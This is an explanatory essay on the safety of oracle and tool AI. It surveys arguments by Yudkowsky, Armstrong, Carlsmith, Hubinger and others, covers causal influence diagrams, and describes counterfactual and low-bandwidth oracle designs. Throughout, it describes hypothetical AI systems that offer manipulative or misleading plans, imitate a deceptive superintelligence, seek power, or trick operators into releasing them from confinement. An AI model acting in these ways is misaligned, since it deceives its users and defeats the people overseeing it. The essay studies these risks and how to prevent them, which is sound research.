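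Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had already criticized question-answering AI in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that answering hard questions takes a powerful search, even if it doesn't feel that way to people. Somebody who glances at a watch and says "7:30" relies on a carefully designed watch and on skills learned in infancy, though they don't seem to be pursuing a goal. Nearly all possible outputs to a hard question are wrong, so the AI needs a process strong enough to find the few right ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software also runs powerful searches but still only displays the results.

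Yudkowsky's reply later in 2012 focused on how an AI would display its plans to people. A route is easy to show on a map, but a chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as promised. The designers therefore need a rule for choosing explanations, and that rule can go wrong just as a rule for choosing actions can. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the answer true and ends the disease at no cost.

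Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2021 online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They discussed a system that plans far better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to look at. If a superhuman AI designs a microscopic machine, it could send the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory, or a person could read the sequence and retype it into an email. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between the two. He argued that "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search".

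To set aside the AI's motives, Yudkowsky imagined a faulty time machine that prints whatever instructions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind and wants nothing, but following its instructions could still be deadly, because some ways to get an enormous number of paperclips involve getting rid of people. This danger comes from how the world works, so any good enough search for plans will encounter it. The same instructions have the same effects however a system produces them, so the danger of following them doesn't depend on whether a plan-writing oracle meets the planning criterion.

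Ngo then suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this could be noticeably less dangerous, but pointed out that somebody could type in the real situation as the hypothetical one. The same planner would then produce plans that apply to the real world. Ngo next suggested training the planner so that it passes on only the broad outline of each plan. This would leave less room for harmful details, although the people filling in the details would have to do more of the planning.

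### How hard the task has to be

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher John Wentworth gives a version of the argument that concerns only the plans. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, Wentworth expects that most of those near the top would involve gathering money, power and other resources, since these help with almost any difficult goal. He also expects most ways of gathering them to be bad for people. Human values are complicated, so only a small share of the plans that work would happen to respect them. A researcher who asked for 100 plans and hoped to find 50 acceptable ones might not find any.

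Ngo replied in the comments by replacing the cancer example with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument's wording fits all of them equally well, but a chess program clearly doesn't need to seize power. Ngo was willing to accept the conclusion for taking over the galaxy, but wanted to know at what point between chess and that task it becomes true, and why.

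A mathematical proof can be hard to find and still be safe to accept. If an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the system. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that it might be possible to build an AI that was superhuman at such proofs without being an agent, because a theorem-prover wouldn't need to model the physical world or persuade anybody. He doubted that proofs alone could protect the world from dangerous AI systems.

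Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide. A commenter on the Wentworth dialogue suggested also asking how isolated the task is from the real world, which distinguishes proving the Riemann hypothesis from founding a company. Curing cancer would be more like founding a company, since a cure has to work in bodies and hospitals and somebody has to pay for it.

Wentworth also counts possible plans, but a particular system may be likelier to write some of them than others. An AI that learned from human plans would probably start by proposing similar ones, and most human plans for curing cancer don't involve seizing power. That protection weakens as users ask for plans better than any people have come up with.

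### What happens when a system ranks a million plans

Even an unbiased system tends to overrate the plan it ranks first. Suppose it ranks a million plans whose true values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its prediction for each plan is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. On average, the top-ranked plan has a predicted value of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4.

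A plan ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the system overrated it. Here, true values and errors vary by the same amount, so error accounts for half of the top plan's apparent merit. The gap between its apparent and true merit grows as the list gets longer.

| Plans ranked | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
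| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. It occurs even with a short list of options and a simple system. If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the one with the highest estimate will seem worth 0.85 on average.

Ranking is still worthwhile in this example, because a plan with a true value of 3.4 is better than 99.9% of the list. Its only drawback for the user is that it falls short of the predicted 6.9. More accurate predictions also help. If the errors were half as large, they would account for only a fifth of the top plan's predicted value.

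The same effect is much worse if the errors concern harm, because a plan with an overlooked harm could kill people, whereas an overrated plan for a shop might earn less than expected. Only one plan in 3,400 on the original list has an error as large as the winner's, about 3.4, so checking a random sample would make the system look more reliable than it is on the plan people are about to use.

Harmful plans may also have an advantage in the ranking, since safety measures often take time and money. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster the system can't foresee, and that whatever makes it disastrous, such as skipping a safety trial, adds 3 points to its predicted value. Only 100 of the million plans would be disastrous, but one of them would come first about 30% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the 3 points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strong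 search is especially dangerous if the features that make a plan look good also tend to make it harmful, and if the system's score leaves out the harm.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate back towards the average according to how uncertain it is. In the million-plan example, it halves every prediction, so the winner's drops from 6.9 to 3.4 and the disappointment disappears. But the same plan still comes first, because the correction changes the order only if some estimates are more reliable than others. A plan with a predicted value of 6 and a typical error of 1 falls to 3, while a plan with a predicted value of 5 and a typical error of 0.5 falls only to 4 and overtakes it. The correction would therefore help with unfamiliar plans if the system knew how unreliable its estimates were for them, but it wouldn't help with a kind of harm that nobody had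 thought to allow for.

### Plans that people won't want to stop

Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) considers a tool AI that takes its readers into account. Suppose its best idea starts with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry this out, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious and stop. The plan would therefore fail, so the tool would rank it low.

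This is an advantage of having people carry out the plans. Armstrong worried about the plans that remain, which work because nobody stops them in time. People will be right to like some of them, but others will do harm that shows up only after it is too late, or will be irresistible to people for bad reasons. Armstrong concluded that such a system has to produce plans that are "ultimately seductive to the human race".

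How far this applies depends on what the system predicts. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the 2012 essay, noted that the tool could predict what happens if people carry out a plan or what happens if it displays the plan. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if people finish it, plan B is worth 6, and an abandoned plan is worth nothing. People have a 30% chance of finishing A and a 90% chance of finishing B. A system that assumes people will finish ranks A first, by 10 to 6, while one that predicts the effect of displaying each plan ranks B first, by 5.4 to 3.

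Armstrong's argument applies to the system that ranks B first. That system ranks a plan higher for anything that makes people more likely to finish it, including a misleading description. The other system doesn't, and it is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. But it would often be less useful, because a plan that people will abandon halfway does them little good. A doctor choosing a treatment also considers whether the patient will stick to it. Designers would be tempted to include readers' reactions for the same reason, and how often people follow AI advice would then affect which plans rank highest.

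The description matters because the best plan might have thousands of technical steps, which nobody could judge without a summary. Armstrong imagined designers telling the system to pick summaries that people will later agree were good. A plan to kill everyone could then be listed as a plan to cure everyone, and a plan to rewire people's minds so that they agree would score very well. The designers could instead define a good summary without reference to people's reactions, but anything they left out of the definition, such as human autonomy, could disappear from the plans. Asking for several summaries and choosing the best wouldn't work either, because the designers wouldn't know what was in the plans being summarized.

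Armstrong also noticed that many of the best plans would make use of the AI itself, because a superhuman AI is an extremely useful resource. Some would have people return to it repeatedly for advice, or build an agent with certain motives. As he put it, the AI may have no preferences of its own, but its plans will tend to use it in particular ways.

### Asking what an expert would write

A language model can produce a plan without ranking anything by its results. A user could give it the title of a report by leading scientists and let it predict the text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think this may be the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of such models. They also see a serious problem, because the model may predict that an AI wrote the report.

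They illustrate this with chess. Somebody shown an exceptionally strong game in 1990 would have guessed that two great human players had played it, but in 2022 the right guess was a computer. By the same reasoning, the more impressive the report a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict what an AI author would write. Some possible AI authors would want to mislead their readers, and an accurate prediction of their writing would be misleading too.

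For illustration, suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to a dangerous AI existing next year, and that this AI would certainly publish whatever report the user asked about. If human scientists have a 50% chance of writing the report without the AI, the model should assign about a 2% chance that the AI wrote the report. If the scientists have only a 0.1% chance, because the user has asked for a complete cure for cancer within a year, the chance that the AI wrote it rises to about 91%. The model is equally honest in both cases, but in the second the user has asked about an event that hardly ever happens unless a dangerous AI exists.

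A model doesn't have to be superhuman for its imitation of a malign superintelligence to be a problem. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a person doing their best to write what such a superintelligence would write. Following that person's advice would be unwise, even though they are no cleverer than anyone else. A weak model's imitation would presumably be less dangerous than a real superintelligence's output, but the user would have lost the main reason for trusting the model.

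So far the evidence is slight. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI, it added at the end that an AI writer had written it. Hubinger and colleagues caution that later training may have taught the model to say this about itself. They are also unsure whether models trained further with human feedback still behave as pure predictors. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by estimating whether a claim is true rather than what an expert would say about it.

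Users could instead describe a world in which a dangerous AI is unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, for example, telling the model that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, then asking what researchers write afterwards. But this can only partly reduce the risk. If the model assigns a 1% chance to a dangerous AI already existing and being able to fake any evidence, then any story with a probability well below 1% is more likely to be that AI's work than to be true. Hubinger and colleagues add that the approach is least safe if misaligned AI is likely to appear, which is when people would most need it.

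### Whether people can check the plans

Karnofsky's proposal depends on people rejecting bad plans, and they can reject many. But even a good reviewer may not be enough protection after a strong search. In the earlier example of a million plans, a disastrous one ranks first 30% of the time. Suppose a reviewer works down the ranking, spots 99% of the disastrous plans and never rejects a good one. If the next plans are as likely to be disastrous as the first, the reviewer will accept a disastrous plan about 0.4% of the time. That is far below 30%, but still about 40 times the risk of picking a plan at random from the list. If the system also learns which plans reviewers approve, the disastrous plans near the top will increasingly be ones that reviewers miss.

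Asking a system for an explanation helps if the explanation shows how it really reached its answer. Commenters on *Tools versus agents* complained that Armstrong had assumed an AI nobody could see into. One suggested recording an AI's inner monologue, as one might a human brain's, and using simpler AI systems to watch more complex ones. Another pointed to spam filters, whose method engineers understand even though they can't interpret every number in it. A third replied that most methods in use were already harder to interpret than that. A reviewer can also understand how a system learns without knowing why it recommended a particular plan.

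Limiting the request reduces the danger more directly. If the system ranked only 100 plans, the list would include a disastrous one less than 1% of the time, so the top-ranked plan would be disastrous at most that often. That plan's average true value would also fall, from 3.4 to about 1.8. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar limit for predictors, which is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have done themselves. Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that it makes sense to restrict a system's abilities and raise them only as far as the task requires, but he didn't think such measures would be enough to make a dangerous task safe. All these limits make the system less useful.

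Comparing independent opinions requires less sacrifice. If two systems with independent errors score the same million plans and people rank the plans by average score, the true value of the top-ranked plan rises from 3.4 to about 4.0. With ten systems it reaches 4.6, close to the best available. But if the systems learned from the same data, they may overlook the same harms, and ten matching scores would then be little better than one. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system asked to predict what an expert would write might imitate a dangerous AI instead. If each run has an independent 1% chance of doing so, 100 runs would produce one such imitation on average. A majority vote could discard it, unless producing or reading it has already caused harm.

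A plan is easiest to check when there is a test that doesn't depend on the reader's judgement. For example, anyone with a computer can confirm the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, although finding them might take years. A computer can also check a formal proof, even one too long for any person to read. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about extending such tests to plans in general, because people don't know how to state formally most of what they would want from a powerful AI.

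Experiments can also help people check a system's proposals. A laboratory can make a new protein and see whether it binds to its target, though Yudkowsky was right that nobody can judge the protein by reading its sequence. Even if most of the designs fail, researchers can keep the ones that bind.

However, testing whether a protein binds doesn't show whether it is poisonous, and checking a proof doesn't show what people will do with the theorem. The president who tries a plan at one branch learns whether it calms that branch's depositors, but not whether it would alarm other banks if every branch did it. Checking a plan or design is easier than finding one only for the properties people test, and a small trial may miss harms that appear only at full scale. For plans that people can try only once, such as releasing an organism into the wild, reviewers have to rely on predictions, possibly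 from the same system that proposed the plan.

### A defence of working on oracles anyway

None of this shows that an agent would be safer than an oracle. An agent could find the same plan through the same search, and would carry it out without giving anyone a chance to object. Even Yudkowsky accepted in 2012 that there was some difference in safety between the two, though he said he hadn't managed to work out exactly what human approval adds.

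Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), addressed a different objection, that oracles can't compete. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that companies would build agents even if safe oracles existed, because an AI that can act is faster and more useful. Byrnes replied that every safe design will face a more powerful and less safe rival, so countries and companies will have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles would be a good place to stop, because they could already provide many of the benefits of advanced AI, such as new technology and better advice.

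He also thought such an agreement would be easier to enforce than most. Inspectors could check that an advanced AI does nothing except put pixels on a screen, but they would struggle to judge whether an agent's effects on the world were small enough. A rogue employee might turn a cautious agent into a reckless one just by deleting a few restrictions, but Byrnes expected turning an oracle into an agent to be harder. Karnofsky's account suggests it could be easy, because his tool and agent differ only in whether the program displays the action or carries it out.

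One commenter warned that a person who is nominally in the loop may have little real influence. In high-frequency trading, for example, waiting for human approval would mean losing the advantage of speed. Companies now sell AI agents widely, so a rule like Byrnes's would require withdrawing products that people already use.

Byrnes assumed that researchers would succeed in making oracles honest and non-manipulative, so his essay doesn't answer Yudkowsky or Armstrong. The assumption matters most for his suggestion that people could ask an oracle how to build a more powerful successor, or a safe agent. A plan for building a new AI would be especially hard to check by reading it, and a small trial might not show how the finished system would behave. Byrnes added a note to the essay in 2022 saying that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

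## Has choice by consequences gone, or only moved?

An agent and a plan-writing oracle can run the same search for a plan and differ only in who carries it out. Whether the oracle is safer depends on which part of an agent makes it dangerous. According to the planning criterion, the dangerous part is choosing actions by their predicted consequences.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a careful version of this view. He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. These systems also "make and execute plans" in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. He put the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than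 10% in 2022.

Carlsmith's clarifications let many oracles count as planners, although the words "and execute" seem to exclude them. He doesn't require a planner to have any particular means of acting, so a system that only answers questions can count. A planner can also consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans. The whole must select its outputs using a model of their consequences, or do something close enough to this that people could predict its behaviour on that assumption.

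A system that only generates plans is not a planner in Carlsmith's sense. His example is a language model that continues a prompt announcing an excellent business plan. The model would count as a planner only if it wrote the plan to promote some objective of its own. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't count either. The Go program AlphaGo does count, but its model of the world covers only the board.

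Carlsmith singles out planners because they can work against the people trying to stop them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. If a system doesn't seek power, he expects people to notice and contain the harm it does before that harm becomes catastrophic.

He doesn't claim that only planners do harm, so a forecast that starts a bank run isn't a counterexample. A counterexample would be an AI system that caused a catastrophe people failed to contain, even though nothing in the system chose its outputs by their consequences. That last condition is hard to check, because the choosing may have happened outside the part being inspected. But if the search extends to everyone involved, the criterion no longer separates systems that plan from tools that don't, since even a rifle would count as planning when the person using it plans.

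### Five places to look

Suppose the newspaper's AI prints a 90% chance of a bank run. The forecast's consequences could have influenced the choice of that number in any of five places:

- The system's computation. Before answering, the AI may predict what depositors would do after each possible forecast, and print the one with the best result by some measure.
- The training signal. The AI may do nothing of the kind when it answers. Earlier training may have rewarded forecasts for what followed them, and left it with a habit of printing high numbers.
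- The rule for choosing among fixed points. The AI may report that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct, and ordinary code outside it may then pick one.
- The user. An editor who wants a dramatic front page may consult several AIs and print the highest figure.
- The organisation. A company may run many versions of the AI and keep those whose results it likes, without knowing why they do well.

The Scientist AI design keeps choice by consequences out of training but allows it, under audited rules, in the code around the predictor. A developer can follow Bengio and colleagues' rule against selecting predictors by the results of deployment. Its customers aren't bound by that rule, and they may still select predictors this way by moving to whichever company's forecasts have served them best.

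An oracle can also plan how to find its answer. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it directs its own work towards a goal, even without access to any outside environment. The paper describes such an oracle as breaking a goal into parts, posing intermediate questions, checking partial results, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. An AI that searches for a mathematical proof can do all of this. It chooses each step by its likely results, but those results are further lines of the proof. Carlsmith's definition covers this kind of planning too. Such planning becomes worrying in the way he describes only if the system also has a good model of people and power, and uses it to choose what to output.

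### A test for incentives

Researchers at DeepMind have developed causal influence diagrams, which show which parts of its situation a system could gain by influencing. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the utility the system is trained to maximize, and a circle for anything else. Arrows show what affects what, and arrows into the square show the information available to the system when it makes the decision.

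Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to influence something as a means to higher utility. There is such an incentive on a variable X if the decision's effect on X, isolated from its other effects, would change the expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the utility.

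One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the diagram has a path through them. The system might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

Side effects don't count as control incentives. If the posts changed opinions but the opinions had no effect on utility, there would be no control incentive, however large the change. Finding no control incentive therefore shows that the system has nothing to gain by influencing X, though it may still influence X greatly.

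The earlier paper *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to predictors. When a forecast is scored against past events, the diagram has no arrow from the forecast to the event. But if the event happens after the forecast is published, arrows lead from the forecast to the event and from the event to the score, so the system could improve its score by making its own forecast come true.

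A path in a diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. The designers must already know what affects what, and the method works poorly when causal relationships change over time.

### A test by changing the world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to test whether a system is an agent. The experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions, lets the system learn about the change, and sees whether it behaves differently. If it does, it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

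Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice made the mouse slip three times in four, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned this would try to go left. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice. So the mouse uses its position as a means to the cheese.

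The answer can depend on whether the experiment includes the process that made the system. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the trained system is frozen and only the training process would adapt to such a change. This makes their notion of an agent much wider than Carlsmith's.

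Including the creation process also exposed a weakness in the diagrams. To remove the incentive to change opinions, Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. Kenton and colleagues note that developers usually build such models from past user data. Suppose that, in those data, people who saw an angry post in the morning clicked twice as often in the evening. A model fitted to the data may predict that angry posts increase later clicks, and the recommender will then show more of them. If users had reacted differently, the data, the model and the recommendations would have been different. By the adaptation test, the recommender is still influencing users in a goal-directed way.

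The 2021 paper warned that the model must predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click on. But its diagram looks the same whether or not developers meet that condition. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so the later one partly corrects his own work.

### Five systems compared

In the invented bank-run case, announcing a probability p of a run makes the actual chance 0.06 + 0.9p. If depositors become slightly calmer, the chance falls to 0.04 + 0.9p. Three predictors react very differently to this small change.

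After a two-point change in depositors' reactions, a predictor trained once on old bank runs gives the same forecast as before. A predictor that developers keep retraining on the latest outcomes moves from 60% to 40%, the new correct forecast. A predictor trained to get the best quadratic score had been announcing 100%, which made the chance of a run 96%. It now switches to announcing 0%, which makes the chance 4% and earns a better score.

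The retrained predictor and the scored one both adapt, but for different reasons. If nobody read the forecasts, the chance of a run would have fallen from 6% to 4%, and both predictors would have lowered their forecasts to match. The scored predictor's forecast changes from 100% to 0% only because announcing it affects the chance of a run. The retrained predictor follows the outcome whether or not people read its forecasts, and nothing in its training favours one outcome over another.

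A plan-ranking oracle is harder to classify. It scores each plan by a prediction made before anyone acts, so no path in the diagram runs through real people. An oracle would therefore pass the incentive test even if it picked a plan because the plan's description would mislead readers. The adaptation test can detect this. In the earlier example, plan A was worth more than plan B, but people were much less likely to finish it. If they became equally likely to finish both, an oracle that predicts the effect of displaying each plan would switch from B to A, while an oracle that assumes people will finish would rank A first in both cases.

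| System | Could it gain by influencing people? | Would its output change if the output had different effects? | Where choice by consequences sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained once on past data | No | No | Nowhere, unless the old data contain the effects of earlier forecasts |
| Predictor retrained on data it has influenced | Not within a round, but a later round may benefit | Yes, because it follows the outcome | Nowhere, unless somebody keeps the best-scoring versions |
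| Predictor scored on outcomes it affects | Yes | Yes, while training continues | In the training signal |
| Plan-ranking oracle | No, since its score is a prediction | Only if its predictions include how readers react | In its computation |
| The same oracle with an obedient user | Yes, through what the user does | Yes | Split between the oracle and the user |

The retrained predictor fits both tests badly. A diagram of one round shows no path from a forecast to its own score, because the data in that round come from the previous model. Over several rounds, a diagram shows a path from today's forecast through tomorrow's data to tomorrow's score. That path matters only if something rewards the learner for its later scores, as population-based training did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues prove their method correct only for systems that choose whatever maximizes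 their expected utility. Simple retraining doesn't choose this way, because it ignores the model's influence on later data.

### An oracle and a person who obeys it

The last row of the table raises an old argument that separating the planner from the actor changes nothing. An agent works out which action would best serve some objective and takes it, while an oracle can work out that action and name it. If a person always does what the oracle names, the person and the oracle together do everything the agent does, so the pair is an agent.

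A standard design in reinforcement learning has the same division of labour. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action would bring. Kenton and colleagues model the critic's only goal as accurate prediction and the actor's only goal as taking the action the critic rates highest. The actor's goal therefore doesn't directly include the reward. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent shows no incentive to influence the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, since the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both.

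Two other diagrams are correct. The more detailed one shows two agents with different goals, and the coarser one leaves out the critic's ratings and shows a single agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their method can also merge two agents that share a goal into one. The method therefore doesn't settle whether an oracle and its user are really one agent or two, but it does show that inspecting only the oracle can miss what the pair is doing.

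Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act), each of which comes in degrees. The Scientist AI is supposed to have plenty of intelligence and little of the other two. An obedient user can supply both by putting a goal in the question and carrying out the answer.

How much this matters depends on how often people follow the oracle's advice. They may have good reason to follow it even when they distrust the oracle. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a player who can open one of 100 doors, only one of which hides a prize. Guessing wins 1% of the time. If there is a 2% chance that the oracle is friendly, following its advice wins at least 2% of the time, even though it is probably lying. For the same reason, a chess player in a nearly hopeless position would probably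 take advice from an oracle that is more likely than not to be hostile.

In both games the player has little to lose. A bank president facing certain ruin might feel the same, but a plan to save the bank could also harm depositors, other banks and the public, who have much to lose. Obeying such a plan can therefore be sensible for the user but reckless toward everyone else.

### Relabelled chess moves

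If a user can turn an oracle into half of an agent, perhaps predictors and agents differ only in what we call them. Suppose a developer trains a program to classify chess moves as good or bad. It seems to be only a predictor. If the developer then connects its output to a board, so that the highest-rated move is played, the same program is a chess player, although its internals are the same and only the name for its outputs has changed.

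The reply is that an oracle doesn't adapt to how people use its answers. If a contrary user always plays the move that a classifier rates worst, the classifier keeps rating good moves highly and the user loses. A system trained to win the game through this user would learn to give the best move the lowest rating. Powerful agents are worrying because they change their outputs to get the same result when people respond differently. If an oracle chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, the result changes when its users respond differently.

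This is a good reply to the claim that acting on an oracle's advice makes the oracle as dangerous as any agent, but it doesn't show that the oracle isn't planning. If an operator deliberately placed AlphaGo's stone on the wrong point, AlphaGo, which Carlsmith counts as a planner, wouldn't detect the change and would plan again from the new position. A system can search hard for good results inside its model without aiming to control what happens to its outputs outside that model.

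The reply does establish that the oracle won't fight its user, which removes much of the danger Carlsmith had in mind. But this doesn't protect other people. A plan for taking over a market may include steps for outwitting competitors and regulators, because a plan they could easily block would rank low. The user can stop at any time, but everyone else faces an opponent that has prepared for their resistance, just as they would if an agent had carried out the same plan.

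The reply also depends on how the oracle was trained. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years is much more likely to become an agent than one scored only on its own answers, and many designs fall between these two. If the safer designs need much more computing power to become equally capable, the extra power could bring back some of the agency they were meant to remove. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

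### Which systems only hide the planning

A predictor trained once on past data can do harm without choosing anything by its consequences. It would be a counterexample to the planning criterion only if it did the harm before people could react. Suppose a government committed to launching nuclear missiles whenever an AI put the chance of an incoming attack above 95%. A single mistaken forecast could then start a nuclear war. This would require no planning by the AI, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. But most of the danger comes from the government's rule, under which a faulty radar could also start a war.

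The retrained predictor is a better counterexample, because the feedback itself can move people far from where they started. Carlsmith's reason for expecting people to contain such harm applies only in part. The drift doesn't resist correction, but if retraining converges, the forecasts become more accurate as the drift continues, so people don't see the inaccurate forecasts that usually reveal a problem with a predictor. This system is dangerous even without planning if the feedback is strong and leads to a bad outcome.

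When a predictor is scored on outcomes it affects, choice by consequences still happens, but it is hidden in training. After training ends, the frozen copy may contain no search and no reasoning about depositors. Everitt and colleagues (2019) note that such a system still acts as if it were pursuing its training reward, so people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent. That comes close to Carlsmith's own standard. The frozen copy is less dangerous than a system that plans as it goes, because it can't find a way round a new safeguard until somebody trains it again.

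The plan-ranking oracle chooses among plans explicitly. If it ranks them by what will happen once people read them, it fully meets Carlsmith's definition, and its action is displaying an answer. If it assumes that people will carry out whichever plan they choose, it makes the plans and the user executes them. An inspector who applied the planning criterion only to the oracle might clear it, although it would become part of a planner as soon as a user began following its plans.

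## Can the influence be removed while the answers stay useful?

An oracle whose answers nobody reads can't influence anyone, but it is also useless, so designers have looked for something narrower to remove. Some proposals try to stop an answer from changing the thing it predicts. Others accept this influence but remove the incentive to use it, so that an oracle can't raise its score by influencing people. A few deal with how an oracle chooses among several answers when each would come true if the oracle gave it, as with the bank's three correct forecasts.

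### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gives whatever output earns it the most reward. It also assumes that at least one possible output would trick people into releasing the oracle from confinement, and that this would earn the highest reward, so the oracle gives that output. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answers would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the incentive to answer well.

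Their counterfactual oracle solves this with a random event called an erasure. Usually no erasure happens. The operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer. Occasionally an erasure does happen, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the event in question, and scores the answer against what happened. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

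where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the question asks about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by tricking readers. In those cases F can't depend on o, which is the condition under which honesty scores best. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

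Suppose the bank in the earlier example would have a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper printed no forecast. In the erased cases, a forecast of p has an average squared-error penalty of (p − 0.2)² + 0.16. Forecasting a certain run, which earned the best score when readers saw the forecast, now has a penalty of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for forecasting 20%. The oracle therefore answers 20%, and when the newspaper prints it, the depositors' reactions lower the chance of a run to 15.8%. The forecast still influences depositors, but that influence doesn't improve the oracle's score.

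The random draw comes after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't give honest answers only in the cases that will be scored. Dai cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's point that if the learner can't predict the draw, the scored cases don't differ noticeably from the others. Good behaviour in the scored cases should then carry over to the rest.

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small simulation that shows the loss of accuracy. A neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the prediction was public, a company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8, after a public prediction of 6. The correct public prediction for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell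 to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. The hidden-case predictions still rank the companies correctly, because publicity raises every profit by the same proportion, so an investor can still use them to pick the best company.

Erasures also have practical drawbacks. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure and a user asks one question a week, the oracle receives feedback about once every two years. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but withhold more answers, and few towns would agree to have flood warnings withheld at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the scoring system must be able to check the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to give patients that treatment in the erased cases without having seen the forecast.

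*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes another way to build a counterfactual oracle, in which the system works out its answer using a model of the world that its designers have altered. The altered model could leave out the people who read the answers, so nobody would have to hide real answers. But the answers would then be only as good as the model's predictions about a situation that may never have occurred.

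Dai disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as safe. For example, an oracle that predicts a hostile government or AI will take over its scoring system might start giving answers that the new controller would reward. An oracle might also predict badly while it is adjusting to a change in the world. The reward formula removes only one incentive, and it does so only if the scoring system stays secure.

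### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. Designers who want more flexible answers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and allow only shorter ones.

People read every answer from this oracle, and its reward depends on what happens next, so it has as much incentive as before to influence them. It has fewer ways to do so, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle announces it.

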